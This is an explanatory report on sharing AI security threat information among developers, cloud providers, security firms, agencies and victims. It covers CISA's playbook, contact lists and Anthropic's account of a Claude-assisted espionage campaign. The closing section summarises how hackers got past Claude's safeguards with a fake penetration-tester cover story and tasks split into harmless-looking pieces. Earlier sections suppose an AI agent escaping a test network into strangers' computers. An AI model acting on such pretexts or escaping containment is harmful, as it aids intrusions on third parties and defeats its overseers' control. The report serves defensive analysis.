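# How governments and companies share information about AI security threats

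## Who holds which information about an AI security threat

Companies and governments share information about AI security threats to help others foresee, detect, stop or trace attacks in which an AI system is the target, the tool or the intruder. Security specialists call this threat information. The practice of sharing it is older than today's AI. American power companies have had a permanent centre for it since 1999, and *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards institute, NIST, gave general advice on it years before the first chatbots like today's.

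AI has brought new parties into the exchange of threat information. AI developers, which train and run large AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), hold the exact words attackers used to ask a model for help, a kind of record that banks and power companies never had. Cloud providers rent out the computers on which the models run, and chip makers supply the processors. Security firms, government agencies and the victim bring the number of holders to six. Each has part of the information about an attack, and that part is often of little use to the holder alone.

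### Three kinds of threat

Some attacks target the AI system itself. A thief may copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough processors can use to run the model. A saboteur may tamper with the training data or the software around the model. A slower method is distillation, in which a company puts a great many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. In an advisory dated 8 September 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused China-based AI companies of doing this to US developers on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). "Attack" is a loose term for distillation, since it need not involve a break-in. It shows up as a pattern across many accounts, which the developer is best placed to see.

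In other attacks, people use AI against somebody else. The developer can then see an unusual amount of the attack without being its target, and the victim may be a hospital or power company that has never done business with the developer.

AI agents, which are models that use software tools to take actions over many steps, can also break into systems without anyone ordering them to. For example, an agent given a security exercise on a closed test network might find a way out and enter a stranger's computers. There would be no criminal to identify. The developer would have a log of every step the agent took, while the victim would see only an intruder. The developer would know the most about the breach but also have the most to explain, which could delay disclosure.

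### What each of the six can see

The AI developer can normally read a customer's requests and the model's answers, and can link them to an account, a payment method and an internet address. It can also compare accounts, and may notice one customer preparing attacks on thirty companies before any of those companies does. The developer does not know whether the customer sent an email or ran a program that the model wrote, and it often cannot tell a criminal from a consultant who is testing a client's defences. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. If a developer has published a model's weights, anybody can run a copy on their own computer, and the developer cannot see the requests or the answers.

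A cloud provider rents machines to the developer and quite possibly to the attacker too. It knows who pays, how many machines run and for how long, and which network addresses they connect to. Contracts and encryption usually prevent it from seeing what the customer computes. A chip maker has records of sales, shipments and faults in its own products. These records help when someone who has stolen model weights needs processors to run them, or when the flaw is in the chip, but not when the attack is a fraudulent email.

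Security firms monitor the computers and email of many clients, so they can see the same file or sender turn up at ten companies in one morning. Nobody has a better view of how an attack spreads, but these firms see very little of how it is prepared. An analyst may guess from an attack's style or speed that an AI model was involved, but the guess may be wrong.

Government agencies can intercept communications, seize servers and compel companies to hand over records, which gives them the best chance of identifying the attacker. Some agencies also examine the models. According to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, which cites the Guardian, US intelligence agencies had early access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But agencies do not ordinarily see inside a private company's network until the company contacts them,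 and they are not allowed to share much of what they know.

The victim knows what the intruder reached and what the loss will cost. It does not know about the intruder's preparations or the other victims, and sometimes does not know that it has been attacked. In a fictional scenario that Johnson and colleagues wrote for teaching, a retailer loses millions of card numbers over several weeks without noticing. The card companies find the breach because the defrauded customers had all shopped there. The retailer does not share the attacker's method, and the same method works on several other retailers in the following weeks.

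### Five kinds of content

For AI threats, it is more useful to sort information by who can act on it and what goes wrong if it leaks than by its form. Johnson and colleagues sort threat information largely by form, into indicators, descriptions of an attacker's habits, alerts, analysts' reports, and settings for security tools. Sorting by who can act and what a leak would do instead divides it into warnings, indicators, techniques, evidence of what a model can do, and the identity of an attacker or a victim.

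A warning is notice that danger is coming, without the detail needed to spot a particular attack. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published one. Six officials signed it, two of them American (from CISA and the NSA). The agencies expected the newest models to transform both attack and defence, and added that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They advised exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing fixes faster, dealing with unsupported software, tightening control over who can log in to what, and rehearsing for a breach, and they conceded that none of this was new. The statement names no attacker or model and contains no addresses to block or test results, so it did not enable security engineers to do anything they could not already do.

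But the agencies were writing for boards and chief executives, who decide on money and staff and can act on a warning alone if they believe it. The statement could have given them more reason to believe it. CyberScoop pointed out that the agencies cite no secret or classified sources for their forecast, so outsiders can judge it only by the agencies' reputation, although American agencies already had access to Anthropic's models. Small firms are in an even weaker position. Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, quotes the security scholar Olivia Shen, who thinks that large corporations will be better prepared and that small and medium-sized ones will be "like sitting ducks". The statement's vagueness let the agencies send it to everybody, because an attacker gains next to nothing by reading it.

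Indicators are the technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address, the fingerprint of a malicious file, or the subject line of a fraudulent email. The people who run mail filters and firewalls can use them within minutes, often automatically, and can search old logs for them. If indicators leak, the attacker changes address and learns what the defenders can see. A wrong indicator may lead the recipient to block legitimate traffic. Johnson and colleagues observe that organisations therefore use indicators from a trusted source at once but may check those from a stranger first.

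The technique, meaning how the attack works, stays useful for longer than the address of an attacker's server, because an attacker can replace a server in an hour but needs more effort to change methods. Security firms can use it to write detection rules, developers can train their models to refuse the requests involved, and the maker of a flawed product can fix the flaw. Other criminals can also copy the technique. Coordinated disclosure is meant to reduce that risk. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and delays publication for an agreed time, so that a fix exists before attackers read about it. This assumes that the maker can fix the flaw and that nobody else will find it in the meantime, and AI weakens both assumptions. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards may work on a competitor's model, and no developer can repair copies of published weights on other people's machines.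 The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

The 2016 list has no separate category for evidence of what a model can do. This evidence consists of test results and session records, which show, for example, how many times in a hundred attempts a model found a certain class of flaw without help. A developer can use it to decide whether to delay or restrict a release, a government to decide what to require of the developer, and a large company to decide how fast it must install fixes. If the evidence leaks, criminals learn which model is worth paying for. Competitors also learn from it, and a developer may withhold it for that reason while citing the risk from criminals.

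Identity needs the most careful handling and is the least useful information to most defenders. A mail filter works just as well without the attacker's name. Police need the name, and the developer and the cloud provider need it to close the attacker's other accounts, but leaking it may send a suspect into hiding, expose an intelligence source or put the blame on the wrong party. The victim's identity is useful mainly to whoever has to notify the victim, and sharing it with anyone else invites lawsuits, bad press and further attacks. But when names are removed, Johnson and colleagues note, a recipient cannot tell whether two reports come from independent sources or from the same one.

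### ISACs, labels and secrets

Most of the systems for sharing this information predate AI. In Presidential Decision Directive 63, issued on 22 May 1998, President Clinton told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks, to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. He left the design to the companies and suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model of an expert body with no regulatory or police role. The directive was for a single centre, but according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the government later asked each sector to set up its own, and the earliest date from 1999. The council, formed in 2003 to coordinate them, now comprises 28 organisations. An AI-ISAC is still being planned.

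The electricity sector's centre, the E-ISAC, is a good one to look at closely. Its chief executive, Ball (2025), in *Testimony of Michael Ball*, told Congress that it serves over 1,900 member and partner organisations and staffs a watch desk day and night. A member reports by email, telephone, web portal or automatic feed. Under E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), the staff remove whatever would identify the member before they pass a report on more widely, unless the member agrees otherwise. The E-ISAC belongs to the corporation that enforces the grid's security rules, but it keeps apart from the enforcement staff, so that a company can own up to a break-in without inviting an inspection. (Any legal duty to report remains. A separate US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share threat information voluntarily.)

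A sender who wants to limit how far information travels can label it. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the work of an international forum of incident response teams, has four labels:

| Label | How far the recipient may pass the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | To nobody; at a meeting, it stays with the people present |
| TLP:AMBER | Within the recipient's organisation and to its clients, where they need to know |
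| TLP:GREEN | Within the wider community, such as security staff in one sector, but not on public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | To anyone |

A variant, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, excludes clients. Anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must ask the source. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol Moving to Version 2.0* (2022) notes that TLP, unlike formal secrecy classifications, is not legally binding. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) acknowledges this too, but describes the protocol as accepted around the world. A company that ignores a label probably faces little legal risk, but sources may stop sharing information with it.

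The law punishes the disclosure of classified information. An agency that wants to share it with companies can "sanitize" it (the 1998 directive's term) by removing whatever would reveal the source, or it can obtain security clearances for company staff. Johnson and colleagues write that clearances are slow and expensive, and that people who are not US citizens cannot hold them. This makes clearances harder to use for AI developers, which recruit worldwide.

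Where companies have staff with security clearances, they can learn of threats earlier. In a programme that the E-ISAC runs with the US Department of Energy, power companies supply data from their networks and receive classified and unclassified findings in return. Ball, who was asking Congress to support the programme's funding, testified that it began reporting to participants on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, in October 2022. Microsoft and CISA made the group public in May 2023. The participants, who together serve more than 90 per cent of US electricity customers, therefore had about seven months' advance warning, which those outside the programme did not receive.

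### A phishing campaign against a power company

In an invented example, a criminal opens an account with an AI developer on Monday and has its model write forty emails, each to a named employee of one power company. The emails claim to be from a firm that services the company's transformers, and they ask the reader to log in and confirm an invoice. On Tuesday he rents a server from a cloud provider and sets up a fake login page. At 8.00 on Wednesday morning he sends the emails, along with similar ones to two other power companies. At 8.20 an employee of the first company enters her password on the fake page. At 8.40 a colleague thinks the email he received looks odd and reports it to the company's security team.

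| Holder | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | From Monday: the text of all forty emails, the names in them, the account's payment details | Whether anyone will send them |
| Cloud provider | From Tuesday: who rents the server and which addresses connect to it | That the login page is false |
| Chip maker | Which data centres bought its processors | Anything about the campaign |
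| Security firm | From Wednesday at 8.00: the sender, the link, and the same pattern at all three companies, which are its clients | That a model wrote the emails, and for whom |
| Government agency | For some weeks: a criminal group has been discussing electricity companies (classified) | Which companies, and when |
| Power company | From Wednesday at 8.40: what the emails look like and, once it has asked around, whose password is gone and what it opens | That two other companies have the same problem |

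The agency has known longest, but it could only warn the power company that a criminal is interested in electricity, which is too general to filter email by. The fastest way to stop the attack would be for the AI developer to send the power company just the subject lines and the supplier's name on Monday. The power company could then block the emails and warn the forty people by name, two days before the first email arrived. This would work even if the model had worded every email differently to slip past filters, because the developer has all forty versions. Nobody would need to know who the criminal is. Closing his account would achieve little by itself, since he already has the emails.

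This works only if the developer notices the reminders. A single polite reminder about an invoice looks like ordinary office work, though forty sent to named staff at one power company look more suspicious. If the developer misses them, the next best option is for the power company to alert the cloud provider at 8.40 on Wednesday. One password would already be lost by then, but taking down the login page would protect all three companies at once.

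The developer also has to know whom to call, and it has no dealings with the power company. It could try the E-ISAC's watch desk. The E-ISAC's guide lists phishing among the things to report and asks for early notice even when the details are incomplete, but it is for members and partners, and the desk might well want to check a stranger's story first. If the developer, out of caution, marked its message TLP:RED, the officer who took the call would need its permission before passing the message to the power company. These delays can use up a two-day lead. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar campaign in which one company worked out that all the targets had attended the same conference, then contacted the organisers and the other firms. They shared information on a conference call, but the emails had already arrived. Their guide advises having agreements in place before an incident.

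## Contact lists made before an incident

An AI developer that spots a batch of fraudulent emails has to know whom to tell, and this is easiest to find out before there is anything to report. The US government's main attempt to settle this in advance for AI is the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published on 14 January 2025. The playbook was produced by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA created in 2021 to plan for attacks and respond to them with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. It gives a procedure for reporting and an address to report to. The personal contacts behind that address came at least partly from two exercises that CISA ran while drafting the playbook.

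### The exercises in Reston and San Francisco

Both were tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined attack. The first took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI specialists. CISA described it as the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants. CyberScoop (2024) adds IBM, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, along with the FBI, the NSA, the Department of Defense, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the military's Cyber National Mission Force. The national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom observed.

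AI developers, cloud providers, a chip maker, security firms and government agencies were therefore all in one room. The published names include no bank, hospital or power company, so potential victims were probably absent.

CISA kept the scenario secret at the time, as organisers of such exercises usually do. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies when an AI incident happens, and had helped the companies do the same for the government. ChatGPT had been public for a year and a half by then, but the agency that coordinates the defence of American infrastructure and the firms that make such systems were still finding out whom to call at each other.

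Romans also wanted new and experienced companies to come away with a common set of terms, FedScoop reported. A young AI company might use "incident" to describe a chatbot giving a customer dangerous advice, while a security firm would normally mean that somebody has broken in. A duty officer who receives a report of an "incident" has to know which of the two it is.

The second exercise, in September 2024, took place in San Francisco at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. It dealt with an incident in the financial sector. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants, who tested a draft of the playbook, included operators of critical infrastructure who were building AI into their own systems. These operators are likely victims of AI security incidents. About 150 specialists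 took part in the two exercises, and CISA credits them with shaping the final playbook.

CISA published the aims of the exercises but no list of what went wrong, so outsiders depend on participants for that. In *Thoughts*, a set of undated notes on one of the exercises, Lucas praises CISA's handling of it but questions its premise. He suggests that companies may already have enough channels and stay silent because they see more risk than benefit in sharing. A single collaborative can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and the company might gladly tell one of them what it would never tell another. Lucas also points out that the government is not a single recipient, because the Justice Department and the Defense Department have different missions and powers. He could imagine contacting any of the participants in some situation, but found it hard to define a rule for telling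 all of them at once.

If he is right, a contact list helps only with the smaller part of the problem. But a company that has decided to share information can still lose a day looking for someone to tell, and it is probably easier to take the risk with a person one has met.

### What a company sends, and where

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) condenses the procedure into a few pages with a tear-off checklist. Everything in it is voluntary.

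A company must first decide whether the playbook covers its problem. The playbook covers the security of AI systems. It leaves out fairness, ethics and what CISA calls AI safety, meaning risks to human life, health, property or the environment, for which companies are to follow their own procedures. A criminal stealing a model is clearly a security problem, but an AI agent escaping from a test is much harder to classify, because it is a break-in from the victim's side and a safety failure from the developer's. After such an escape, the company would also have nobody to name under the checklist's heading for the "malicious actor".

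The company then writes to a shared JCDC mailbox. Partners of the collaborative and outsiders use the same address, so a firm with no prior relationship can also make contact. Alternatively, the company can fill in an encrypted web form. A partner that uses the form should also email its JCDC representative, presumably because the form may not reach the right person quickly. Details of an unpublished way to exploit a flaw go through a separate page for vulnerability reports because they are too sensitive for ordinary email.

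The checklist has nine headings:

| Heading | Examples of what CISA wants to know |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether it is an incident, an attempt or a flaw; whether the information is first-hand; how sure the sender is |
| Detection | How the company noticed; internet addresses, file fingerprints and times |
| System and network flaws | Which known flaws attackers are using |
| AI systems affected | Model name, version and source; any agents or outside platforms in use |
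| Users or victims | Sector, location and number; outside systems the model could reach directly |
| Wider effects | Spread to other systems, suppliers or critical infrastructure |
| Countermeasures | What the company has done, such as going back to an earlier version of the model |
| Attacker | Identity or resemblance to a known group, with a level of confidence |
| Technical data | The hostile request to the model, together with the model's answer |

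Most of this would suit any computer break-in. The main exception is the last heading, which covers the AI developer's own records. The entry on systems the model could reach is also useful because it serves as a first list of people to warn. CISA sensibly accepts reports with some headings left blank, since a company that waited to fill in all nine would report very late.

The checklist has no item for the name of a person CISA can call back, or for what that person is allowed to do. This omission is odd, because the document was written after the discovery that neither side knew whom to call.

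The fact sheet does not require a specific label on reports, but CISA commits to following any TLP marking on the information. The 2015 Act protects only indicators and defensive measures as the law defines them, so it does not cover everything on the checklist.

CISA checks each report it receives, combines it with other information, removes identifying details and decides what to do. It may pass on material that helps others detect the attack, publish an advisory, work with partners against the attacker's servers, or identify the victims and notify them. It can take these steps in parallel. In the phishing example, notifying the victim matters most. The developer emails the JCDC on Monday, and CISA, which is more likely than the developer to have a contact at the power company, calls the company that afternoon. But the fact sheet sets no deadline for replying to a report or notifying a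 victim. Whether the power company gets two days' warning depends on somebody reading the mailbox, understanding the message and knowing whom to call.

### The people behind the mailbox

In January 2025 CISA promised that its playbook would be a "living document" with regular updates, and CyberScoop published an opinion piece predicting updates throughout that year. CISA does not appear to have issued a second edition. Its website still has the 14 January 2025 version of the fact sheet, and its page on the exercises describes the playbook as still to come.

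The staff matter more than the text. The JCDC has a small federal workforce and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and maintain contacts with other agencies. On 25 July 2025 its contract with the technology firm ICF expired because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, had not renewed it in time. One anonymous source told Cybersecurity Dive that the collaborative went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, and another confirmed a loss of more than 100. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its work but would not specify them. A one-year extension was awaiting approval in the secretary's office, reportedly along with over a thousand similar requests.

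CISA's partnership division also stopped all communication with its foreign partners during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, according to one unnamed person familiar with the matter who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. The person said officials abroad had to learn from the press that the agency was retreating. According to the same report, the JCDC was expected to keep some international ties. If this single-source account is accurate, foreign officials still had the right names and numbers, but their contacts were under orders not to answer.

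CISA lost about a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The administration's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time posts, while the acting director was telling staff that the agency would hire over 300 people. The larger framework for talking to infrastructure companies had also lapsed. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that more than a year passed before DHS announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a set of advisory councils with an initial life of two years. The councils may well help officials and companies get to know each other again, but they meet to give advice and cannot answer emergency calls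 at night.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the project. Four weeks later CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result. An AI developer with something to report in November 2026 could therefore plausibly have gone first to CISA, which had a published procedure, or to the task force, which had the president's attention.

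CISA is still working on AI. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that in September the three agencies urged AI developers to share more intelligence with one another, with cloud providers and with firms that resell access to several models. On 30 November CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*, the agency has added over 200 people and plans to add more than 400, against a shortfall of nearly 1,000 since January 2025. Even if all of them arrive and nobody leaves, CISA will have several hundred fewer people than when it published the playbook, and the new hires will not have taken part in the Reston exercise.

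There is no public information on whether anyone has kept the names from 2024 up to date. The mailbox probably works, but it would be unwise to assume much more without phoning to check.

### Contacts for flaws, crimes and states

Other fields have had longer to work out how to keep contact lists current. The simplest method is for each organisation to publish its own contact details. RFC 9116, a 2022 technical specification by Edwin Foudil and Yakov Shafranovich, defines security.txt, a small text file that a company puts in a fixed place on its website so that people and programs can find it. The file must include an expiry date and at least one way to make contact, in order of preference if there are several. It can also include an encryption key, the languages the security team reads and a link to the company's disclosure policy.

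The expiry date is the clever part. Foudil and Shafranovich recommend setting it less than a year ahead, and after it passes nobody should rely on the file. A company that forgets about its entry therefore ends up with one that is visibly out of date, which is safer than an old address that looks fine and leads to a former employee's mailbox. (Somebody can of course renew the date without checking the address.)

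But the file is meant for people who have found a flaw, and the specification advises against using it during a break-in. An intruder who controls the website can change the file and might then receive the warning. A digital signature reduces this risk if the sender checks it. A report may also end up at a customer service desk if the organisation has no disclosure programme. In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published advice on running one. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the advice calls for a public policy on how to submit, test and track reports.

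Police forces need a faster channel because a provider may delete its logs within days, while a formal request for evidence from another country can take months. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, had more than 70 member countries by the end of 2024. Its Article 35 requires each of them to run a point of contact that is available 24 hours a day, every day. If the phishing server in the earlier example is in another member country, the police contact in the victim's country asks its counterpart there to have the data preserved. The foreign authorities then secure the data for at least 60 days, and the victim's country sends the formal request in that time.

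Article 35 requires each country to give its contact trained and equipped staff. If the contact cannot itself handle legal assistance or extradition, it must be able to coordinate quickly with the authority that does. These requirements are evidently meant to ensure that the person who answers a call can do something about it.

The United Nations opened a directory of national contacts in May 2024 for governments that need to reach one another about a serious cyber incident, perhaps to ask whether an attack came from the country it seems to have come from. Joining is voluntary, and more than 100 of the 193 member states have done so. A state can name both a diplomatic contact and a technical one, which is useful because the engineer who can trace an attack is rarely allowed to speak for the government. Twice a year, the UN secretariat sends the contacts a test message to check whether they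 answer. The test can reveal addresses that no longer work and staff who are absent, but not how a government would respond to an embarrassing question from a rival.

Companies cannot use either network directly. An AI developer in California that learns of an attack on a hospital in Ghana can write to the hospital, if it finds an address, or ask an American agency to use its channels. An international list helps the developer only if it has a working contact at the American agency.

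### A line between Washington and Beijing

China, the country with which the United States would most need to discuss an AI incident at short notice, does not belong to the Budapest Convention. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next round due by November. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

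Details of how the channel works are not publicly known, including which office would answer at each end, whether anyone is on duty at night, what counts as an incident, and whether the two sides have exchanged a test message. It is therefore too early to call the channel a working contact.

It could still be valuable, especially for an incident that neither government ordered. If an American developer's AI agent got into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for a state attack. A prompt message that the agent had escaped from a test, with the time and the addresses involved, could prevent retaliation, but getting the recipient to believe it would be the hard part. MeriTalk reports that the US agencies wrote in their advisory on distillation, only 17 days before the announcement, that the Chinese government was probably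 aware of what the companies were doing.

Earlier lines of communication between the United States and China give limited encouragement. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for disputes over cybercrime requests. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon knew whom to contact and asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China declined.

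### What a usable entry contains

An entry in a contact list should let a stranger reach somebody who can act, at a bad hour, while part of the recipient's network is in an intruder's hands. For the power company in the phishing example, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Duty officer, security operations, day and night |
| Deputy | Shift manager, network control room |
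| Authority to act | May block senders, reset passwords and disconnect servers without asking anyone |
| First channel | Shared mailbox, with an encryption key |
| Second channel | Telephone line that does not run over the company's network |
| Clearance | Deputy: secret. Duty officer: none |
| Last tested | 8 March 2026, 3.10 a.m.; answered in 11 minutes |

The entry gives a role because people change jobs. A named expert may know more than anyone else at the company, but an entry that lists only her name stops being useful when she resigns, and people outside the company won't find out until an email bounces or, worse, goes unanswered. A role can also stop working as a contact if the organisation abolishes it or lets the contract of the people who fill it expire, as the JCDC's experience suggests. A good list can also include names under each role, because senders are more likely to confide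 in someone they know.

Deputies cover for the first contact during holidays and illness. They should not depend on the same building, shift or manager as the first contact, because one event could then make both unreachable.

A contact who lacks authority is harder for outsiders to spot than an address that no longer works. The contact may answer at once but then spend the night trying to reach a director who can approve shutting down a server. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 tells organisations to name the staff authorised to contain an attack and to rehearse their plans, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. In the same article, John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, cites the company's finding that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. A vendor has reason to stress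 speed, but even if the true figure were an hour, a chain of approvals would be too slow. An AI developer's contact instead needs the authority to close an account, save its records before routine deletion, and stop a running agent.

The second channel is for cases where an intruder is reading the company's email. A warning sent to a compromised mailbox would reveal to the intruder that the defenders have noticed the intrusion, and perhaps how. An internet phone on the same network is little safer. The list should also be kept somewhere other than the company's servers, which may be locked or switched off when someone needs it. A printed copy in the control room is enough.

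Recipients may also worry that a call is fraudulent, especially when a stranger urges them to reset forty passwords. A shared contact list helps them as well as the caller. A duty officer who gets such a call can hang up, look up the developer's number in her own copy and call back. This takes a few minutes, while checking the caller's identity without the list might take hours.

The clearance field lets an agency check in advance what it can share with each contact. If only the deputy holds a clearance, an official with classified information can ask for the deputy at once, and will know to prepare an unclassified version for the duty officer. Many companies would have to write "none", but it still helps the agency to know that before calling.

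All these details are useful to an attacker too. With a list of the people who can disconnect a power company's servers, an attacker would know whom to impersonate, or whom to distract during an attack. That is a reason to publish only a role and a general address, as companies do in security.txt, and to share the rest only within a closed group, as the UN does with its directory. The closed list then stays accurate only if members tell one another about changes.

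If a contact list omits the date of its last test, readers can't tell which of its other fields are still correct. A test message sent during working hours will reveal that an employee has resigned or that a mailbox is full. Finding out whether the deputy answers, and whether the duty officer is allowed to disconnect a server, requires calling at 3 a.m. and asking them to go through the steps.

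## What Anthropic told others about the 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed in its own records that hackers were using Claude, its AI model, to break into other organisations. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is still the main public account. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers built a program that fed Claude one small task at a time, and they told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. They targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into "a handful" of these.

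### From detection to publication

Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the campaign in mid-September, and human investigators took over. Logan Graham, who leads the company's tests of what its models can do if misused, later told Congress that the detection came within two weeks of the first hostile activity Anthropic could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detection.

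These dates give only a range for the notification lag, the time between an attack and the victim hearing of it. If detection took the full two weeks and Anthropic gave notice on the last day of its investigation, an organisation attacked at the start would have waited 24 days. Others may have heard within a day or two. In an example from the report, Claude needed two to six hours to go through a victim's database, so the earliest victims probably heard too late to prevent a theft. Late notice could still help them, because Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its lasting access to other teams. The words "as appropriate" do not specify whether Anthropic told all 30 targets or only those the hackers had entered.

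Anthropic has not publicly named the authorities or the victims, or described how it reached them. CISA had published its reporting procedure eight months earlier, but there is no public record of whether Anthropic used it. The company already had a contact in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, including Claude before release, but it is unknown whether the warning went through CAISI. Graham said that Anthropic shared indicators with partners, including other AI developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements. Those contacts probably existed before the campaign. Nobody has said whether Anthropic already had a contact at any of the 30 targets or had to find one.

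Anything Anthropic shared with US recipients in October was also shared while the 2015 Act was not in force. Congress let the Act lapse for over six weeks, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. There is no public evidence that the lapse delayed Anthropic.

### What the November report contained

Anthropic published a good deal about how the attack worked and almost nothing that a security engineer could type into a search box:

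| Kind of content | Published in November 2025 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Less skilled groups may soon attack on this scale; other developers' models are probably open to the same misuse | Which organisations faced the most danger |
| Indicators | None | Internet addresses, file fingerprints, account details |
| Technique | The stages of the attack, the cover story, the splitting of work into harmless-looking tasks, the use of open-source tools | The hackers' actual instructions and code; the products whose flaws they used |
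| Evidence of what the model can do | An estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work; an admission that it sometimes invented results | Session records, failure rates, the calculation behind the estimate |
| Identity | A Chinese state-sponsored group; the victims' sectors | The grounds for blaming China; the victims' names and countries |

Anthropic reasonably kept the victims' names private, but it didn't give even a count by country, which left room for misunderstanding. Graham's written testimony describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies. At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", and Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* refers to approximately 30 US targets. Some of the global companies may well be American. Anthropic could have clarified this in one sentence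 without identifying anyone.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later explained some of the grounds for blaming China in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks. Office hours are weak evidence, since they fit anyone in that time zone and a careful impostor can imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure is much stronger evidence, but outsiders would need the addresses to check it.

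### The dispute over indicators

Complaints began the next day. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report had no indicators and that existing tools could already detect the techniques in it. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who made the same complaint and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer. It also quoted the researcher Daniel Card, who dismissed the whole thing as "marketing guff".

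Card's suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic ends the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence and mentions that its own investigators relied on Claude. Readers without any data can't tell how much of the report is warning and how much is advertising.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail. She asked to see prompts (the instructions typed into the model), code samples and failures, and to know how often humans had to step in. These details would help defenders judge how soon to expect similar attacks from less capable groups, though they wouldn't help anyone block an address.

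Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop, adding that the company had not wanted to release them to the public. Tipping off the attackers was less of a concern than usual, because Anthropic had closed the group's accounts weeks before and the group knew it had been caught. But some of the indicators may have come from victims, or from a government that wanted them kept quiet.

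The reply answers the criticism that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but only for defenders that had an agreement. A chemical manufacturer without an agreement could not check its own network for signs of the group. Private sharing also did not help outsiders test Anthropic's claims.

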